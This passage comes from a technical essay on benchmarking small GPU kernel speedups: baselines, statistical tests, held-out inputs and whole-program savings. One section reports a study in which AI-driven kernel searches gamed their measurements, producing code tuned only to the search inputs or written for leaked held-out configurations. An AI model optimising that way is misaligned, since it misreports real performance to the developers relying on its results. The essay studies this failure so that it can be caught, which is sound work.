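A speedup can also change because the baseline becomes faster or slower. This happened in the competition for the RNGD chip, where the organizers introduced a new compiler release and a new grading program partway through but still calculated scores from the old official baseline runtimes. Chun had reproduced those runtimes to within 1.2 percent on the old system, but on the new one the organizers' unmodified baseline scored 0.9623 instead of 1.

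A kernel two percent faster than the baseline on the new system would therefore have scored about 0.98 and looked like a slowdown. Dividing Chun's final score of 9.293 by 0.9623 gives a speedup of about 9.66 over the baseline on the new system. The correction hardly matters for a gain this large, but it is almost twice the size of a two-percent gain. Because the compiler and the grader changed together, it's unclear from the data which of them caused the shift. A developer can avoid the problem by timing the baseline again after every update.

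The baseline's settings can matter more than its version. Ouyang and colleagues compared the same AI-written kernels against PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, under several settings on the same L40S. The table shows the share of tasks on which the kernels were faster.

| Setting of torch.compile | DeepSeek R1, Level 2 | OpenAI o1, Level 2 | OpenAI o1, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37% | 19% | 4% |
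| CUDA graphs backend | 52% | 37% | 26% |
| Maximum tuning | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| Maximum tuning without CUDA graphs | 32% | 19% | 6% |
| Reduced overhead | 28% | 8% | 2% |

R1's score ranges from 28 to 52 percent, which is a wider gap than the one between the L40S and the A10G. A developer who tries several baseline settings and reports only the slowest will overstate the gain. The fairest baseline is the fastest setting that a user could reasonably choose.

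### Build and runtime settings

The candidate's build and runtime settings can also have a large effect. Liu and colleagues reran one Accelerate Bench version of GROMACS, a widely used program that simulates molecules, without changing the source code. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the baseline depending only on those settings, a more than sevenfold difference.

If a candidate uses different settings from the baseline, the developer can't tell how much of the gain comes from the new code. Timing the new code with the old settings, and the old code with the new ones, separates the two effects. If only the new settings help, a user can get the gain without changing the code.

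The GROMACS result is an extreme case. When Liu and colleagues used the best configuration they had found for each unmodified program as the baseline, the agents' average scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. In an earlier set of 476 runs, only 40 of the agents' programs used compiler or build tuning.

A gain can also depend on other changes in the code. In QiboTN, a program for simulating quantum circuits, one modification gave a speedup of 1.01 on its own and 6.4 after another modification was in place. Rejecting a one-percent gain can therefore discard a useful change, and multiplying separately measured speedups can give the wrong total.

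### Testing on new inputs

A gain may also depend on the inputs the developer used for timing. Nava Garcia and Reguly changed the shape of the simulated region without changing the number of grid cells, and runtimes varied by 0.8 to 34.6 percent. On an MI300A, a combustion simulation with 16.8 million cells took 141 seconds on a 256 × 256 × 256 cube and 190 seconds on a flat 1024 × 512 × 32 block.

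Automated searches can make this dependence worse because they select for whatever improves the measured score. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested this with 22 kernel-writing tasks on one Apple M1 Pro, ten from scientific computing (Metal-Sci) and twelve from cryptography (Metal-ZK). In each search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a kernel, and the system kept a new version only if it scored higher on a fixed set of inputs. Gallego then compared the final kernel with the original on a held-out configuration, which might be a new size, parameter or kind of data.

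Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed 65 searches. In 53 of them, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the search inputs. On the held-out configuration, 16 of those 53 kernels (30 percent) either gave wrong results or had a speedup below 1.05. The table shows six of these failures.

| Task | Model | Speedup on search inputs | Speedup on held-out input | Cause |
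|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the parameter value in the search |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for certain sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | A subroutine needed too many registers in the new mode |
| Monte Carlo sampling | Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong output | Code only for 8, 16 or 32 dimensions |
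| Sorting values into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method tuned to evenly spread data |
| Wave equation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | Original kernel already near the memory limit |

Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test. Gallego attributes nine of the sixteen failures to code tuned for the measured configurations, two to errors in code that the search never ran, and three to methods that suited only the measured inputs. The remaining two, including the wave equation, were harmless because the held-out input left almost no room for improvement.

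An average speedup over several inputs can hide a slowdown on some of them. Opus 4.7's kernel for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13 over three grid sizes, but it ran at about 0.96 times the original speed on the two larger ones. Its speedup on the smallest grid must therefore have been about 1.57. On a held-out grid of intermediate size, it ran at 0.94 times the original speed.

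The 30 percent also leaves out gains that shrank but still passed. On a task that simulates the motion of many bodies, Opus 4.7's speedup fell from 2.83 to 1.24. Gains can also grow, as with GPT-5.5's Monte Carlo kernel, which had a speedup of 7.19 on the search inputs and 18.6 on the held-out one.

Timing noise makes some of the smaller results uncertain. In *Metal-Sci* (2026), an earlier paper on the scientific tasks, Gallego reports that a kernel's held-out speed, as a percentage of the hardware limit, can shift by tens of percentage points between sessions. Comparing both kernels in one session removes much of this variation but perhaps not all. On the heat-equation task, two final kernels showed no gain on the search inputs and had speedups of 0.86 and 0.82 on the held-out size. If noise caused those readings, the eight failures between 0.88 and 0.97 may not be real slowdowns. But noise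 of this size can't explain a drop in speedup from 8.14 to 0.90.

A held-out test also works only if its contents are hidden from the model. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four final kernels included code written specifically for it. Those kernels passed, so the 30 percent doesn't include them. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, this code disappeared. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, but GPT-5.5's held-out speedup on one of the tasks fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

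*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) also found failures on new input shapes, in a larger collection of 2,638 AI-written kernels that had already been accepted as correct. Of those that could be tested on a new shape, 18.1 percent failed.

Researchers disagree about whether code specialized for one shape should count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues vary the values in their hidden tests but keep the shapes fixed, because they consider this specialization a legitimate optimization. Gallego's task descriptions required kernels that work for any valid parameters. Specialization is reasonable when an application always uses the same shape, as long as the kernel handles other shapes correctly or rejects them. The developer has to limit the claimed gain to that shape.

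### Reporting a gain from one machine

A report on a small gain should name the exact GPU model, the number of units tested, the driver, and the versions of the compiler and libraries. It should also give the build settings of both programs, the number format, and the shapes and values of the inputs. For KernelBench, for example, Ouyang and colleagues specify an L40S with a 300-watt limit, Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.5.0 and CUDA 12.4.

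The report should include the power limit and the actual clock speed during the test, not just the configured clock speed. On one cluster that Sinha and colleagues studied, every GPU had a configured maximum of 1,530 megahertz but ran at 1,300 to 1,440 megahertz during matrix multiplication. If the developer tested several input shapes, the speedup for each shape is more informative than the average speedup.

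The claim should cover only the conditions tested. For a hypothetical kernel, it might read: "On one H100 at 1,500 megahertz, with driver 550.54.15, CUDA 12.4 and PyTorch 2.5.0, our kernel was 1.9 percent faster than PyTorch with TF32 enabled (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4 percent) when multiplying 4096 × 4096 matrices. We did not test other GPUs or shapes." Claiming that the kernel is "two percent faster on H100s" would require tests on several H100s and on the range of shapes users are likely to need.

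## When a statistically real gain is worth having

After confirming a gain on one machine, a developer still has to decide whether to adopt the candidate. Statistical significance doesn't settle this, because even a tiny gain becomes significant with enough repetitions. Detecting a gain of 0.01 percent at a CV of 0.7 percent takes about 61,000 pairs of timings, according to the sample-size formula in the section on statistical tests. Collecting them at 2.6 seconds per run would take less than four days, but the candidate would save less than a second in every two hours of computing.

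### Testing against a minimum gain

The *minimum gain of interest*, m, is the smallest improvement that would matter to the program's users. The developer should choose it before measuring, because afterwards it is tempting to set it just below the result. To test whether a gain exceeds m, the developer subtracts m from the average log speedup before dividing by the standard error:

t = (mean of d − ln(1 + m))/standard error

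The thresholds for t are the same as in a test against zero, such as 1.81 for eleven pairs. Equivalently, the candidate passes if its whole 90 percent confidence interval lies above m. The table shows four invented results with m set to 0.5 percent.

| Measured gain | 90% confidence interval | Compared with zero | Compared with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% to 0.14% | Faster | Too small |
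| 0.3% | −0.4% to 1.0% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.2% | Faster | Undecided |
| 1.2% | 0.9% to 1.5% | Faster | Large enough |

This test needs more measurements, because only the part of the true gain δ that exceeds m counts:

n ≈ 12.4 × (σ/(δ − m))²

At a CV of 0.7 percent, it takes about seven pairs to distinguish a true gain of 1 percent from zero and 25 to distinguish it from 0.5 percent. It takes about 610 pairs to distinguish a true gain of 0.6 percent from 0.5 percent.

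The RNGD system used a looser rule, which required a candidate to pass a test against zero and show a measured gain of at least 0.5 percent. With a standard error of 0.14 percent, a candidate with a true gain of 0.4 percent would meet that minimum about a quarter of the time. This rule is reasonable when accepting a slightly smaller gain does little harm, but it doesn't support a claim that the true gain is at least 0.5 percent.

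The smallest gain worth adopting depends on how much computing it affects and how much work adopting it takes. Someone who runs a one-hour program once a week would save about an hour a year from a two-percent gain, and checking the new code could take longer than that.

For a company with millions of servers, much smaller changes matter. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta looks for code changes that slow its services. One of its platforms has about 800 such slowdowns a year, and about a tenth of them raise processor use by only 0.005 to 0.01 percent. Together, these tiny slowdowns would have wasted around 4,000 servers, or roughly 50 each. A speedup of the same size would save about as much.

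Whether a small gain is worth pursuing often depends mainly on how much of engineers' time it takes. Meta (2026) reports that AI agents can shorten an investigation of a slowdown from about ten hours to 30 minutes, which makes smaller changes worth pursuing. False alarms also take up engineers' time. According to Wang and colleagues, 99.7 percent of the alarms from typical detection algorithms would be false in Meta's environment, so the company had to develop its own methods.

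### From a kernel to a whole program

A kernel is usually only part of a program, so a gain in the kernel shrinks when measured against the program's total runtime. Amdahl's formula, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the share of the total runtime saved when a part that takes up a share f of it speeds up by a factor s:

saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

If a kernel takes 5 percent of the total runtime, speeding it up by a factor of 1.2 saves 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 0.8 percent. A factor of 1.02 saves about 0.1 percent, and even reducing the kernel's runtime to zero would save only 5 percent.

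In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels, the median speedup of correct kernels was 1.0008. In a kernel that takes 5 percent of the runtime, a gain of that size would save 0.004 percent of the total. Few users would have a reason to adopt such a kernel, even if the gain were reproducible.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another. Suppose a GPU spends 10 milliseconds on each batch of data while the CPU spends 12 preparing the next. Cutting the GPU's time to 8 milliseconds saves nothing, because the GPU still has to wait for the CPU.

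A change can also move work without reducing it. Wang and colleagues describe a subroutine that uses more processor time only because engineers moved code into it from elsewhere, while the total stayed the same. Similarly, a candidate kernel can look faster because some of its work now happens in a preparation step that the script doesn't time.

Timing the whole program would reveal both problems, but it detects small gains poorly. At a CV of 0.7 percent, confirming a saving of 0.1 percent takes about 630 pairs, while a handful of pairs can confirm the two-percent gain in the kernel that produces it. Meta's monitoring system therefore measures individual subroutines. If a subroutine accounts for 0.1 percent of a service's processor time, a slowdown equal to 0.005 percent of the total is a 5 percent change in that subroutine, which is much easier to detect. A developer can likewise time the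 kernel to confirm a gain, calculate the overall saving from the kernel's share of the runtime, and run a shorter test of the whole program to rule out a large loss elsewhere.

### AlphaEvolve's gains in production

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the one written by Google's experts, with "a corresponding 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time".

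The two figures are compatible. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, its runtime fell by 18.7 percent, so a total saving of 1 percent implies that it took about 5.3 percent of the training time. If its runtime fell by 23 percent, the implied share is about 4.3 percent. Novikov and colleagues don't publish the actual share, so readers can't check the calculation.

They say they timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, and kept half of the input shapes out of the search. But they don't give the number of shapes, the number of repetitions or a confidence interval. It is also unclear whether they measured the 1 percent during training or calculated it from the kernel speedup.

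A 23 percent gain is much larger than the noise in most careful timings, so the kernel probably became faster. The 1 percent saving in training time is less certain, partly because an average over shapes may not reflect how much training time each shape takes. Suppose nine of ten shapes have a speedup of 1.25, and the tenth, which accounts for 90 percent of the kernel's runtime, has a speedup of 1.05. The average speedup is 1.23, but the kernel's total runtime falls by only 6.3 percent. With the kernel at 5.3 percent of training time, the total saving would be 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent. Timing training steps that alternate between the old and new rules would measure the saving directly.

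Even if the saving was smaller than reported, it may have been worth having, because training large models is expensive and the search took little of the engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues write that the search replaced several months of engineering work with days of automated experiments, although in their announcement they put the engineering work at weeks. In a May 2026 update, the AlphaEvolve team reports further production results but doesn't explain how it measured the 1 percent saving.

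The evidence for AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic is stronger, although the gain is smaller. The heuristic recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the computing resources in Google's data centers. These resources would otherwise sit idle, for example because a machine has free processors but no free memory. Google confirmed the simulated gain with measurements after deployment, but Novikov and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for this figure either.

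AlphaEvolve also correctly removed unnecessary bits from a circuit design for a future TPU, but the software that later turns the design into hardware independently made the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues consider it useful to make such changes earlier in the design process. But if the later software would have removed the bits anyway, removing them earlier doesn't improve the finished chip.

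### How much runtime AI-written kernels can affect

Kernel benchmarks usually report speedups but not the kernels' share of a real program's runtime. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured both on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. They had language models write kernels for the first 60 KernelBench tasks and excluded four on which an output of zeros would pass the correctness check. On 22 of the remaining 56, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a correct kernel that beat the fastest of three PyTorch baselines, with a median speedup of 1.235.

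They then recorded how much time seven workloads spent in each GPU kernel. They classified matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels from optimized libraries as already optimal. Most other calculations, such as normalization, sums and table lookups, counted as "addressable", meaning an AI-written kernel might speed them up.

Agarwal and colleagues projected the total saving by multiplying the addressable share, the fraction of tasks on which the AI-written kernels won, and the runtime saved at the median speedup. They wrote 12 new tasks for recommender systems, which choose products or ads to show users. AI-written kernels won on five, with a median speedup of 1.552.

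| Workload | Addressable share of runtime | Published projection of total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, in training | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| Recommender, in training | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, in use | 46.1% | none |
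| ResNet-50 image classifier, in training | 55.3% | none |
| Recommender, in use | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The projections for language models appear too high. All the published projections multiply the addressable share by a factor from the recommender tasks, 5/12 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 0.148. The KernelBench results are more relevant to language models and give a factor of 22/56 × (1 − 1/1.235), or 0.075. With that factor, the projected savings are 0.7 to 1.3 percent, which fits the paper's summary of roughly 1 percent.

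The recommender's projected saving of 8.63 percent is also less precise than it looks. With only 12 tasks, the fraction of wins has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A single lookup kernel takes 37.4 percent of the runtime when the recommender is in use. If an AI-written kernel speeds it up by the median factor, the projected total saving is about 16 percent, and if not, it is about 3 percent. The published figure is an average of these two outcomes.

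Whether the library kernels are already optimal is also debatable. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel by 23 percent on TPUs and an attention kernel by 32 percent in one GPU configuration. These results don't show that the A100 kernels can be improved, but even a small improvement there would matter. In the larger language model, the "already optimal" kernels take 85.9 percent of the runtime, so a speedup of 1.02 across all of them would cut total runtime by 1.7 percent, more than the projected saving from all the addressable kernels.

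### Accumulating small gains

Small gains can add up to a large one if the developer keeps them. Ten true speedups of 1.01 in the same program multiply to 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, a 10.5 percent gain. But each change has to speed up the whole program by 1 percent and keep its effect when combined with the others. If ten different kernels each take 5 percent of the runtime and each becomes 1 percent faster, the total saving is only about 0.5 percent.

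A high minimum can prevent small gains from accumulating. Five 2 percent gains would compound to 10.4 percent, but the RNGD system's early rule, which required 3 percent per change, would have rejected all of them. In practice, few changes passed it. Chun didn't compare runs under the early rule with runs under the later paired test, so it's unclear how much the switch contributed to the final score.

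A minimum of 3 percent also becomes harder to meet as a kernel improves. Chun estimated the shortest time the chip would need to load each kernel's weights, the model parameters used in the calculation. The final ffn kernel took 1.11 times that long. If the estimate is an accurate limit, which Chun doesn't claim, the kernel had room for at most three more gains of 3 percent.

Accepting smaller gains also has drawbacks. Chun analysed 1,354 pairs of test jobs, with each job lasting up to 70 seconds. With two jobs running at a time, that is up to 26 hours of testing in a 12-day run, not counting time in the queue. More tests also mean more false acceptances, and every accepted change can make the code harder to understand and maintain.

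Developers can reduce the number of benchmark runs they need by testing several small changes together. At a CV of 0.7 percent, detecting a gain of 0.3 percent takes about 68 pairs of runs, so testing five such changes separately takes about 340. Together they gain about 1.5 percent, which takes about five pairs to detect. However, a combination can pass even if one of its changes is harmful.

In a competition, a small gain can be valuable even if it saves little computing time. Chun's final score ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard, and the teams in sixth and eighth place were within 0.4 percent of it. A real gain of half a percent could have moved it up a place. But the grader's scores for identical programs differed by up to 1 percent, so luck could also have decided the order.

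### Instruction counts, simulations and compiler schedules

Developers can avoid timing noise by using a measure that gives the same result every time, such as the number of instructions a program executes or the number of clock cycles it takes in a simulator. Some compilers also schedule each operation and report the length of the schedule. With a fixed program and input, such measures can reveal a difference of 0.01 percent without thousands of repetitions.

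But a better result on such a measure may not mean a shorter runtime. An instruction count gives every instruction the same weight, although reading a value from main memory can take a hundred times as long as an addition. A candidate that replaces ten additions with one lookup in a large table executes fewer instructions but may run more slowly. Repeating the count wouldn't reveal this, because the error is systematic. The problem doesn't arise when the calculated quantity is itself the goal, such as the file size of a phone app.

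*Waypoint* (2026) uses a mathematical model of matrix multiplication on CPUs to choose tile sizes. Even after unpromising options are ruled out, searching all the rest is slow, so the researchers used OpenEvolve to develop a faster rule. The rule is 18,851 times as fast as that search, and its choices have estimated runtimes within 1.94 percent of the best ones found. Giving up two percent can be a good trade when the search would delay the program. But both runtimes come from the model. If the model is wrong by five percent for some tile sizes, the actual loss could be larger than 1.94 percent, or the rule's choice could even run faster than the search's.

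Early in the RNGD run, a candidate normally ran on the chip only if its compiler schedule was at least 3 percent better. Four candidates for the qkv kernel had predicted gains of 6.7 to 14 percent, but none gained more than 2.7 percent on the chip. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since repeated runs of the same qkv program typically differed by only 0.5 percent under the early grader.

Across 18 accepted changes, the actual runtime was between 1.75 and 2.38 times the scheduled time. Because this ratio varied, a shorter schedule did not reliably predict a proportionally shorter runtime. For example, if a candidate's schedule is 10 percent shorter than the current version's but its ratio is 2.2 instead of 2.0, its runtime is 0.9 × 2.2/2.0 = 0.99 times the current version's, or only 1 percent shorter.

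Some of the variation in the ratios may be noise, because each actual runtime came from a single run and some included the variable delay between the two halves of the chip. Chun found that the schedule reflected large structural changes but missed the small gains the system was searching for. The system therefore kept using the schedule to filter out unpromising candidates, but used runs on the chip to decide which ones to accept.

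Filtering saves time on the chip, but it can discard a good candidate that looks worse in the schedule than it is. A developer can estimate how often this happens by running a random sample of the rejected candidates on the chip. If several of them beat the current version, the filter is too strict.
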